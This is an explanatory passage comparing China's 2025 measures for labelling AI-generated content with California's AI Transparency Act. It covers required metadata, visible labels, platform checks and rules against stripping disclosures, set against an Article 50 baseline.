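China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must add metadata containing their name or code and a content number, and in many cases a visible label. The rules encourage invisible watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files and tell viewers if it indicates that a file is AI-generated. They must also warn viewers about files without such metadata if the uploader declares the use of AI or the platform finds signs of it. The platform then adds its own name and a content number to the metadata,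 which could help someone like Li trace a copy to the original post. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels, or supply tools for doing so. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months, which comes closer to tracing accounts than anything in Article 50.

California's AI Transparency Act covers generators with more than a million monthly users. Providers must offer an optional visible label and a free detector that doesn't reveal personal information. They must also put a hidden disclosure in each picture with the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier. The law has no general ban on users removing marks, but a provider that learns a licensee has disabled the hidden disclosure must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A 2025 amendment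 postponed the law's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms from 1 January 2027. Large platforms will then have to show users any standard provenance data and, where feasible, must not knowingly strip it from files. From the same date, websites that host downloadable generators must not knowingly offer ones without the required disclosures, a restriction on open-weight models that Article 50 doesn't impose.
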